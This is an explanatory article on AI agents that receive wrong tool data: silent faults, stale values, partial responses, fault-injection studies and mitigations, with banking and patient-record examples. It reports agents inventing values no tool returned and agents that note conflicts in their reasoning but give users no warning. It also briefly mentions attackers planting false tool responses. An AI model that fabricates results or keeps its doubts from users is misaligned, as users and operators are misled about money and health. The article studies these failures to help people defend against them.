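# Wrong tool data in AI agents: why agents trust it, and how financial and medical data are cross-checked

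## How an agent uses tools, and the ways a tool response can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and calls on other software to do it. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by continuing the text it is given. The software an agent calls on is known as its tools, which can include a search engine, a database, a share-price service, a calculator, the interface to a hospital's patient records, or a second AI model. When somebody asks an agent for an account balance or a blood result, the figure in the answer comes from a tool, and if that figure is wrong, the agent usually has no better one to offer. Most such errors are accidental, such as when a stored copy is out of date, a query is missing a filter, or a long list stops at the first page. They can still lead the agent to make a payment from an account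 without enough money in it, or suggest a dose based on another patient's blood test.

### One turn of the cycle

In an AI agent, the model requests tool calls and the developer's program runs them. *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that declares the inputs the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a request that follows the schema and stops. The program runs the request and adds the result, called the tool response, to the conversation. The model then makes another request or gives an answer, and this repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The model receives the schema and the result, but never the code behind the tool.

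When a customer asks for an account balance, the model writes a call with the tool's name and the account number. The bank's software looks up the account and returns structured text with a status of "ok" and a balance of 4,310.55, which the model reports to the customer. Suppose the software read a copy of the ledger from last Friday, and the customer has paid $3,000 in rent since then. The balance is wrong, but the response has the same status, field name and number format as a correct one, so the model can't detect the error from the response alone.

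The instructions, the user's question, the earlier messages and every tool response so far make up what developers call the context. The context is separate from what the model learned in training, the process that sets the model's internal numbers from a huge body of text and then ends. Training gives the model general knowledge, but it can't provide this morning's balance. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) points out that live readings, current statuses and records in private systems all change after training, so the model can get them only through a tool.

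A model is least able to check the facts for which it most needs a tool. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of wrong tool output, gave models a broken calculator. A person who does not know what 120 × 131 is still expects a number around ten thousand that ends in a zero, and a model that learned arithmetic in training can in principle check the calculator's output against a similar expectation. For the balance of one account or the haemoglobin of one patient, training gives the model at most a sense of which numbers are possible.

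### Explicit errors and silent faults

An explicit error is a failure that the tool reports, such as a timeout or a refused permission. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a response can carry a flag that marks it as an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool that rejects a departure date in the past and returns the reason, so that the model can correct the date and try again. If a request is malformed or names a tool that does not exist, the protocol sends a different kind of error. The specification lets developers choose whether to show this error to the model, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of developer documentation, says it never reaches the model.

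A silent fault is a tool response that looks successful but is wrong. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, set three conditions for it: the call appears to succeed; the information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task; and nothing alerts the agent or the user to the problem. In their example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, and the agent describes them as "the records".

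Most reported tool failures are explicit errors. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found 14,829 failures in public bug reports for tools that use MCP. Of these, 10,393 (70%) were explicit errors and 1,939 (13%) were well-formed but incorrect output. These percentages are shares of reported failures, not of calls, and the share for incorrect output is probably too low because someone has to notice a silent fault before reporting it.

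In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research databases the sort of slightly wrong requests that an agent might write, such as "organism=human" where the database expects another notation. Eleven of the 15 answered at least one such request with a success code and the wrong content. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Of the 14 on which the researchers could test long lists, six returned fewer records than requested, without an error. Three dropped a filter whose value contained a typing mistake. Because the mistakes were deliberate and the tests covered scientific databases rather than broker or hospital systems, the results show how easily such faults can be provoked, not how often they occur in everyday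 use. These faults matter because agents respond more to an explicit error than to wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

### The kinds of wrong response

*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, groups twelve types of fault by how visible they are to the agent, while Sethi and colleagues divide eight types by whether the response signals them. Sorting faults by what is wrong with the content is more useful for choosing a check, because a comparison that exposes an old price will not catch a price in the wrong currency.

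| Kind | Financial example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | A price service refuses the request because the login has expired | The laboratory system times out before it returns a potassium result |
| Stale value | Friday's share price, returned on Monday afternoon as the current one | A medication list from before a hospital stay, with a drug that the doctors have since stopped |
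| Partial response | Three months of transactions without the last page | The first ten entries of an allergy list, when penicillin is the eleventh |
| Wrong entity | The share price of a company with a similar name | The haemoglobin result of another patient with the same surname |
| Wrong unit or period | One quarter's revenue in place of the year's | A body weight of 154 pounds in a field that the dose calculation takes as kilograms |
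| Text made up by a model-backed tool | A summary of an earnings call that includes a profit forecast nobody gave | A transcript of a consultation that includes a dose the doctor never mentioned |

A stale value was once correct but is now out of date. It often comes from a cache, a copy that a service stores for speed, which wasn't updated when the original changed. The age of the value can't be determined from the number alone.

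A partial response can be wrong even when every item in it is true. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, cut short a read of revenue figures so that it returned only half the rows. The agent reported the sum of those rows, 32,000, as the total for all rows, but the real total was 48,750. In the extreme case, the response is empty. To pass the *AgentCheck* test, an agent has to treat an empty response as missing data, not as a negative finding. In a medical record, for example, an empty allergy list may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody has asked.

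Part of a response can be lost at several points between the database and the agent. A request typically goes from the agent to a wrapper (a small piece of code that translates for the service), then to the service's programming interface, or API, and then to the database. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures by hand in 15 biomedical databases and traced 52 of them to the API and 25 to the wrapper. For example, one database shows the organism for a certain metabolic model on its website but returns an empty field for it through the API. The researchers chose databases in which they already had possible weaknesses to investigate, so the 91 cases don't show how common such failures are, but they do suggest that errors often arise before the agent reads anything.

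A tool can return a value that is fresh, complete and accurate but belongs to the wrong entity. Kraishan mentions a share symbol that does not match the company in the question. Dip and colleagues found a similar problem with ignored filters, where the database returns a correct count of a larger set than the one the user asked about. In another similar error, the entity and number are right but the unit or period is missing or wrong.

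Model-backed tools use an AI model to write their responses. Examples include a summarizer, a transcriber, and a sub-agent that does part of the main agent's job. An ordinary database returns what someone stored in it, right or wrong, whereas a model-backed tool generates a response that may not correspond to anything real. In a 2024 example from Sun and colleagues, an object detector labels a tomato as an apple, and the next tool plans its actions around the apple. They consider a confident error much harder to deal with than one the tool marks with a low confidence score.

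Tools that take actions can also fail silently. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline task in which the booking tool returns "success" for a change that never reached the reservation. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it is wrong, even though the tool response supports its claim.

An agent invents a result when it reports a value or a completed action that no tool response contains, and the fault is then the agent's own. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a balance query to which the tool returns the garbled value "#Zx!!" and the agent replies that the balance is $4,182.30. Cleaner data would remove what prompted this particular invention, but a second data source would not show where the $4,182.30 came from. Finding that out requires comparing the agent's answer with the tool responses it received. The literature sometimes also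 uses "fabrication" for results the agent did not invent. Kaynar and colleagues apply the word to the 32,000, although the agent was adding up real rows, and Sethi and colleagues apply it to an agent that passes on "#Zx!!" as the balance. Published fabrication rates therefore mix the agent's inventions with faults that it only repeated.

An attacker can also plant false tool responses. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise developers for evaluating agents' performance but not their scepticism.

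### Why a format check catches few of them

The obvious safeguard is to check that each response has the right form. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can publish an output schema that lists the fields in its responses and the type of each. The responses must then match the schema, and the receiving software should verify that they do. This check is worth doing because it takes little effort and would stop "#Zx!!" in a field that requires a number, or a laboratory result without a value.

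A schema check stops few other errors. The specification gives the example of a weather tool whose schema requires the temperature to be a number but mentions Celsius only in a description written for the reader. Another of its examples returns 72°F for New York. If that 72 were put in the Celsius field, it would pass the check, as would yesterday's temperature or the temperature in a different city. A developer could add a permitted range, which would stop 72°C but not a plausible 22°C from yesterday. A schema for a list also doesn't usually set the number of items, so a list with only half of a patient's prescriptions would pass too.

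More elaborate rules had the same problem. Dip and colleagues tested a method that learns from correct responses which fields appear, what type they have, which values are always positive and how the fields relate to one another. The learned rules raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a silent fault and in 6.2% of runs without one, so an alarm did not indicate a fault. Because the faulty responses were well formed and internally consistent, the researchers could expose the faults only by sending the same service more queries and comparing the counts.

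### Fault injection

Most of the evidence on how agents treat wrong data comes from fault injection, in which a researcher deliberately corrupts or breaks a tool response and records what the agent does. The method has long been used in dependable computing, and engineers also use it on live services to find weaknesses before customers do. It is especially useful here because the researcher knows the true value, whereas in ordinary use nobody has a list of which responses were wrong.

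To test how an agent handles wrong tool data, researchers put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Iannillo and colleagues' layer reads each call, decides by a repeatable random draw whether to interfere, forwards the call or alters the response, and logs what it did. It requires no changes to the agent or the tool. For a fault to be silent, the altered response must still look normal. Kraishan changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, while the call still reported success. In Sun and colleagues' test, a calculator returned 21 (one wrong digit), 205 (wrong magnitude) or −25 (wrong sign) when the correct answer was 25. Accuracy fell sharply for every model and every alteration, except that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped with the wrong sign.

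Such choices make the tests hard to compare. In Kraishan's test the fault occurs only once, so an agent that repeats the query gets the correct number. In Dip and colleagues' test it occurs on every call, so repeating the query returns the same wrong number and may falsely reassure the agent. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) separates two tests for a similar reason. One uses faults that software can detect, such as timeouts and partial responses, and the other replaces correct outputs with plausible wrong ones.

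Some injected faults also have no effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs that Kaynar and colleagues set up with a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The partial-response fault was triggered in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing because the response had no suitable content to cut. They counted all these runs, which probably makes their rates of harm a little low. Detection rates, by contrast, can be too high. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool call had succeeded and nobody had tampered with it, so part of the 58.8% detection rate for silent faults may come from agents that would have reported a problem anyway.

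He and colleagues also object that counting how often agents adopt a false value, that is, use it as if it were true, does not separate agents that overlooked contrary evidence in their context from agents that failed to look for it. Agents choose their own queries, so the contrary evidence may not have reached the context when the agent first uses the value. In 44 runs, an agent adopted the false value and valid contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs, and afterwards in the other 27.

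## Why agents accept wrong tool responses

Agents often accept a wrong tool response even when they could have answered correctly without the tool. Sun and colleagues saw this in 2024 with their broken calculator. Accuracy fell up to 47% below the same models' best without a calculator, because the models tended to copy the wrong number and justify it. The researchers had pasted a single calculator result into the question. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 newer models tools they could call themselves, corrupted the responses, and counted how often the false content reached the final answer.

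### The test of 14 models

For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, which sorts questions by how quickly their answers change. The agents wrote their own queries, and each query returned up to five results that another model had rewritten to support a false answer. For a question asking who is chancellor of Germany, the false answer was Olaf Scholz (a former chancellor), 11 (the answer to a different question) or Teslan Fengrave (a made-up name).

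In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise three documents without seeing the text. They could ask the sub-agent, a second AI model, for a five-sentence summary of each one. The replies were stored summaries in which the researchers had either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. One summary described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using convolution, although the paper being summarised is famous for using attention instead.

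The third tool was a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. The agents used it on 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers altered every number it printed. If the true output was *o*, the agent received

*o′ = s × o × r* or *o′ = s × o ÷ r*, with *r = 1 + p/100*,

where *s* is either 1 or −1, and *p* lies between 1 and 100 for small errors and between 101 and 10,000 for large ones. With *p* = 20, a true result of 50 comes back as 60, 41.67, −60 or −41.67.

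The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent put the false content into its final answer, out of those in which a tool response contained it. The override rate is the same share, but only for items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
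| Web search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Made-up answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

No model resisted wrong responses from all three tools. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, adopted 4.9% of the small code errors but 67.7% of the plausible wrong search answers. Across models, the adoption rate for these search answers ranged from 41.1% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 83.4% (GPT-5.4 nano). Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, though not with every tool.

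Most of the 14 models are small or mid-sized, so the researchers also ran 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible false answer in 49% to 59% of cases and had override rates of 33% to 40%. The researchers ran each question only once, so the estimates are too rough to rank the four models (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%). Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem is confined to small models.

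Errors also compound when a task needs more than one tool. Six models worked on 54 tasks that required them to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. When the tools worked, the agents solved 98.4% of the tasks with search and 98.8% with a sub-agent. When both the fact and the calculation came back wrong, they solved 19.8% and 26.2%. In the search version, the agents adopted the false fact in 62.6% of cases and the false calculation in 52.7%. If they resisted the two errors independently, they would avoid both in about 0.374 × 0.473 = 18% of tasks, close to the measured 19.8%. An agent that chains five or ten tools has more chances to go wrong, although this test covered only two.

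### Why the override rate is the fairer test

A high adoption rate does not by itself make an agent unreasonable. Developers add tools because tools usually have better information than the model. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once from memory only and once with uncorrupted tools only. GPT-4o's two answers disagreed on 14.1% of the questions. The tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions and the answer from memory on 2.7%, and both were wrong on the remaining disagreements. Siding with the tool is therefore a good rule for GPT-4o. It would be a bad rule for QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, because memory was right and the tool-based answer wrong on 33.4% of questions, while the reverse was true on only 5.6%. Since the tools were uncorrupted, QwQ probably used them badly.

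The override rate excludes cases in which the agent had no better information. In web search, adoption of plausible answers rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones, as one would hope from an agent that trusts search more when its own knowledge is likely to be out of date. But the override rate hardly changed, at 53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that no news since their training could have changed, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

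Even the override rate somewhat overstates overreliance when the fact is recent. Yang and colleagues' instructions gave the date as April 21, 2026, so there was some reason to doubt a model's remembered answer about a fast-changing fact, even when that answer was correct. Permanent facts and arithmetic give better evidence of overreliance. The four GPT models in the main test solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own. On the problems they could solve, they still adopted the code executor's small errors 49% to 60% of the time.

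Lucky guesses can also inflate the override rate. The researchers repeated the sub-agent test on four-choice questions about long documents. The agents picked the answer supported by the false report 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. But without the report, the models averaged only 40.3% on these questions, where guessing would give 25%. A model that guessed at random would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of questions, so some of the "overridden" answers were probably lucky guesses. The override rate was lower on two other sets of harder tasks, at 47.3% for questions that require several searches and 21.4% for arithmetic word problems.

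### What makes a false value convincing

Plausibility is the best-supported candidate cause, because Yang and colleagues varied it directly. Agents adopted a plausible search answer more than five times as often as the answer to an unrelated question. They also adopted made-up answers almost three times as often as unrelated but real ones, even though the researchers meant the made-up numbers and dates to be absurd (one replaced the year 1971 with 54543). A likely explanation is that agents rejected values of the wrong type, such as 11 for the name of a chancellor, more readily than false values of the right type, such as the made-up name Teslan Fengrave.

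In the code test, the sign of a wrong result affected adoption more than the size of the error. Half of the problems had the sign reversed. When errors were small, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, for an average of 35.5%. A stale price or a missing unit conversion seldom changes a number's sign, so 56.3% is the more relevant figure for ordinary data errors. Adoption also depended on how easily a model could check the calculation. The rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms.

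Sun and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Their models' rejections correlated much more strongly with how many characters of the correct answer had changed than with the numerical size of the error. For example, changing 123 to 119 is a small numerical error but replaces two of the three digits. All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million. This is a concern for account balances and company revenues, which are often that large, although current models may not show the same pattern.

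### The error message and the content

The evidence that agents react more to error messages than to content comes mainly from Kraishan, who ran six models through 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. The explicit errors in these trials called for different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to do without a missing tool and rewrite a call when a parameter has a new name. Agents still flagged every type of explicit error at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. They flagged a problem in only 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, and some of those flags may have been false alarms, since they also flagged 26.8% of clean trials. If false alarms were as common in the corrupted trials, agents recognised the wrong value in only about 44% of cases, since (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) is 0.44.

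Kraishan concludes that agents watch the error channel and not the content, and compares them to human operators who accept automated output because nothing in its presentation warns them. The trials measured the gap in detection, but they don't establish this explanation for it. A wrong number is also harder to recognise than the word "timeout", so an agent may have checked the number and been unable to tell it was wrong.

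In the calculator study, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer in only 23% of cases when it was shown the broken calculator's output. When Sun and colleagues asked it only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were wrong, it judged 79% of them correctly. The other models also did well on this narrower task, and the larger ones spotted most of the wrong results even for problems they couldn't solve themselves. At least some of the failures therefore seem to occur because models don't check outputs that they know enough to check.

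### The tool channel

Models might also trust information more when it comes from a tool. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool response, as something the user had found, and as background text under a heading. For the code executor, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong results when they came from the tool, 1.8% when the user stated them, and 3.8% when they appeared as background text.

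The other tools showed no similar effect. Agents adopted false search results 75.4% of the time when they came from the tool, 77.4% when they came from the user and 82.7% when they appeared as background text. For the sub-agent's summaries, all three rates were between 36% and 39%. If agents trusted tool responses just because they came from a tool, the effect should have appeared here too.

The code comparison also changes more than the channel. In the tool version, the model had instructions to use the tool to solve the problem and had just written a program to do so. When a user supplies the number, the model can do the sum itself, which these models do well. The researchers caution that the versions differ in tool access and in the structure of the interaction. The experiment shows that the set-up matters a great deal for code, but not that the channel alone is responsible.

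Cheng and colleagues give a more technical reason. They argue that unless someone puts tool output back into the context, it bypasses the model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in the context to one another, and the model must accept it as it is. This is hard to reconcile with how agents work, since the program that runs an agent routinely puts every tool response into the context. The search results above also suggest that models treat tool output much like other text.

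### Training on tools that work

The most common explanation is that models have learned to trust tools because the tools in their training and testing worked. Yang and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks for tool use measure whether an agent picks the right tool and calls it properly, on the assumption that the response is correct. Robustness tests have also been slow to include silent faults. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) breaks tools in various ways, but lists plausible wrong data and stale data among the faults for future versions.

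Methods that train agents to recover from errors have a similar bias. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), a simulator responds to the agent's incorrect calls and is instructed to return a single message that begins with "ERROR:". This training can teach a model what to do after an explicit error, but it doesn't expose the model to wrong responses that look correct.

This explanation is a reasonable inference. Nobody outside the large AI companies can see what their models trained on, and a proper test would require training the same model with and without faulty tools. Yang and colleagues came closest when they trained three models on successful examples with correct tool responses. If practice with working tools makes models more trusting, all three should have adopted false answers more often afterward. The adoption rate rose by 12.1 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B, fell by 6.1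 in Gemma 4 31B and barely changed in Qwen3-30B. But this training used only 194 examples, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of the far larger training that produced these models.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

An agent can notice that a tool response is wrong and still pass it on. Yang and colleagues found that agents made more tool calls when the responses were false, especially with the code executor, as if looking for confirmation. The researchers then used another model to examine the written reasoning in runs that ended with the false answer.

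Two Qwen models show their full reasoning. In the code test, among runs that ended with a wrong result, the larger model's reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 96.0% and the correct number in 64.2%, but the user received a warning in 6.9%. For the smaller model, the reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 87.9% of such runs and the correct number in 73.0%, but the user received no warning in any of 355 runs. With search, the reasoning included a conflict in half to three fifths of the runs that ended with a wrong result, and the correct answer in 18% to 28%.

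The label "conflict" also covered remarks about rounding and formatting, so the figures for the correct number are more informative. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning. These summaries mentioned conflicts less often in most cases, but they may leave out doubts. The researchers looked only at runs in which the agent ended up wrong, so the results don't show how often a doubt led to the right answer.

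Across the search and code tests, agents warned users about the data in only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false value. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which gave one in 53.3% of its wrong search answers. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%. Doubts that an agent leaves out of its answer don't protect users who read only the answer. No experiment has established why agents leave them out. The instructions asked for a single final value on the last line, which doesn't encourage a caveat, but Muse Glimmer had the same instructions in the search test and still warned users.

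### Reasoning models

Evidence conflicts on whether models that reason at length before answering catch more errors. In Yang and colleagues' test, the thinking versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors than the ordinary versions with every tool. For the larger model, adoption fell from 75.7% to 57.7% with search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with code. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often.

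These results may be compatible. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent wrote about it after the tool response, and acknowledges that this misses agents that noticed but said nothing. Yang and colleagues' Qwen models often did this, expressing doubt in their reasoning but giving no warning in the answer. The 9.3-point difference also covers all the faults in the test, most of which were explicit errors, and it came mostly from the Qwen pair. For Claude, the result depended on the statistical method, and for DeepSeek, the difference could have been due to chance.

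The effect of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the task. In the calculator study, it raised GPT-3.5's correct answers from 23% to 46%. When the model only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, reasoning lowered its score from 79% to 70%. Sun and colleagues found that most of these errors were false rejections, which happened because the model miscopied the problem while working through it. A developer who wants an agent to adopt fewer tool errors has some reason to choose a reasoning model, but it would be a mistake to rely on that model to report bad data.

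### Telling the agent to check

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools can be wrong. In 2024, Sun and colleagues briefly warned GPT-3.5 that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers and asked it to verify the output, and its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 81%. In the accept-or-reject task, however, such hints also led the smaller models to reject many correct results.

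Kraishan tried a similar instruction in a longer task, asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference to the detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Yang and colleagues tested more specific instructions on six models. The "Compare" instruction told the agent to compare the response with what it already knew. "Verify" told it to make one substantially different follow-up query or calculation if the response conflicted with its knowledge. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user. Each cell in the table below gives the rate at which agents adopted plausible false content, followed by their accuracy when the tool was correct.

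| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Yang and colleagues recommend "verify", which lowered adoption of false answers for every tool and barely reduced accuracy when the tools worked. "Compare" had a larger effect on search and summaries but also made agents doubt correct data. Most of the accuracy loss with search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It also encountered the false answers in far fewer runs than usual, which suggests that it often skipped the search and answered from memory.

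The averages don't show how much the models differed. "Verify" nearly halved the adoption of code errors by GPT-5.4 nano, from 60.4% to 31.3%, but had no effect on Gemma 4 31B. "Disclose" raised Muse Glimmer's adoption of the sub-agent's false claims from 49.9% to 61.5%. Developers can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

Several things could explain why Kraishan's line had no effect. Kraishan suggests that judging a single output on request is easier for a model than noticing an anomaly while carrying out a plan. The standard instructions in that test were also to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which conflicts with stopping to check. In addition, "briefly check" doesn't specify an action, while "verify" requires a new query. The result may also be specific to the models, since Kraishan tested the line on only one pair of Claude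 models, and some of the models Yang and colleagues tested hardly responded either. The results support adding a specific verification instruction, but it should be expected to prevent only a modest share of errors. Even with the best instruction in the table, agents still adopted two thirds of the plausible false search answers.

Cheng and colleagues had even less success. They tried to resolve conflicts between tools and memory by adding a warning about misinformation, rewording the question as one about opinions, and retrieving additional documents, but report that none of these worked effectively.

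### Labels, training and steering

A tool provider could label each response with how reliable it is. Yang and colleagues added such labels to false search results and told six models to consider them. The adoption rate was 70.3% for results labeled "low", 74.9% for those labeled "high" and 75.4% for those with no label. Naming a source made even less difference, with adoption at 72.2% for results labeled Reuters and 72.0% for those labeled Reddit. No label had a reliable effect when the models weren't told to consider it. A bigger problem is that the researchers knew which results were false, whereas a provider that knew this about its own data would correct it. Labels can therefore warn that a kind of source is generally weak, but not that a particular response contains an error nobody has found.

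Further training did little better. Yang and colleagues tried several standard methods on three open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and change. Training the models to imitate successful examples, including some in which an agent had resisted a false response, lowered adoption in one model, raised it in the other two, and made all three less accurate with correct data. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, lowered adoption in every model, but by less than five points. Rewarding correct answers preserved accuracy and lowered adoption only in Qwen3-30B. In a separate trial, training Gemma 4 12B to match a teacher model's output reduced its accuracy with correct search results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and slightly raised adoption.

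These experiments were small, with a few hundred examples each, so larger ones could succeed. Training has worked for explicit errors. Kraishan cites PALADIN, which trains agents on failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. The comparison is a little unfair because an explicit error clearly signals when the model should behave differently. With silent faults, the model has to learn to distrust only some responses, and the text may not show which ones are wrong.

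It may be somewhere inside the model, however. Yang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three models just after the first result from the code executor, in runs where the model accepted that result. From this activity, a simple statistical classifier could tell correct results from false ones with a score of at least 0.993 for each model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the classifier could have picked up a side effect of the corruption, such as an unusual number of decimal places, and models don't necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from them.

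The researchers then tried to use it for activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. The pattern they added was the average difference between the activity after false results and after correct ones. On 100 new problems, weak steering lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with them from 23% to 29%, without doing harm when the results were correct. At four times that strength, accuracy with correct results fell to 10%. In Gemma 4 31B, weak steering cut accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%, and steering in the opposite direction improved it. Because steering can reduce accuracy, it isn't ready for a bank or a hospital, and it requires access to the model's internals.

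### One false response among true ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, seems to contradict much of this. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. They replaced one tool response that the answer depended on with wrong or irrelevant material, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool responses. They did this 3,175 times with three models. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

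The two studies differ mainly in whether the agent could still find the true answer by searching again. In the workshop study, every later tool call returned correct data, so an agent that searched again could correct itself. In Yang and colleagues' search test, every call returned results edited to support the same false answer, and the researchers removed any result that still contained the true one. This left only the model's own knowledge to contradict the false answer. The workshop runs also began with questions that the agent had already answered correctly, which made recovery more likely.

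Kraishan's results, from a test in which the fault occurred only once, fit this reading. After a silent fault, agents left the simulated files, bookings and accounts in the same state as a separate fault-free run in 60.4% of trials. Agents vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3%. The single wrong value therefore did little measurable damage. Kraishan warns that this measure leaves out what the agent told the user, who may still have received the wrong number.

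*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports that in 54.8% of runs, the agent recovered without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant material, but usually not fluent false evidence. A silent recovery is fine for the person who asked the question, but the organisation that runs the agent gets no report of the faulty source, which will supply the next agent too.

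Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee recovery either. In Kraishan's trials, agents that treated the response as a problem recovered in 55.6% of cases, compared with 55.7% for those that didn't. The rates are this close partly because they combine different kinds of fault. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it were more likely to recover, but the link weakened once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which proposes a monitor outside the model for silent failures, cites a comparison of nine models in which the models best at rejecting bad data were not consistently the best at recovering from it.

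Querying the same tool again helps only if the fault has gone, so whether the fault lasts matters at least as much as whether the agent is suspicious.

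## Stale data and how agents lose track of its age

When a tool has no newer value, querying it again gives the agent the same number with a new retrieval time, which makes the number look more recent than it is.

### As-of, publication and retrieval time

Every value an agent receives has an as-of time, when the value was true; a publication time, when the source released it; and a retrieval time, when the tool fetched it. The response may give only one of these or none. Suppose a customer asks at 10:00 on Tuesday what their savings in a fund are worth. The fund's manager calculated the latest price from the closing prices at 16:00 on Monday and published it at 18:00. The tool fetches that price as soon as the customer asks, so its retrieval time makes it look current, but it is 18 hours old. If the market fell on Tuesday morning, the agent will overstate the customer's savings even though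 all the software worked as intended.

Developers therefore need to find out which of the three times a field called "timestamp" or "updated" holds. For a blood result, the as-of time is when the blood was drawn, not when the laboratory reported the number.

An old value isn't necessarily stale. A company's revenue figure for 2024 remains correct unless the company restates it, but it becomes stale as an answer to "what is the latest annual revenue?" on the day the company reports its 2025 revenue.

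### Where staleness enters

The source itself can be out of date. If a doctor has stopped a drug and nobody has updated the record, every query to that record returns the old medication list.

A cache adds further delay, depending on how long the developer keeps each copy. *ToolCaching* (2026), which proposes a caching system for agents, calls a single expiry time for all responses "either wasteful or unsafe".

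Data can also go stale in a third place, the agent's context, which developers easily overlook because it doesn't look like a data store. A tool response stays in the conversation while the record behind it changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a response as stale if it is still in the context but a new read of the same resource would return something different. This definition works for the context but doesn't cover a source that is itself out of date, because a new read would return the same wrong value.

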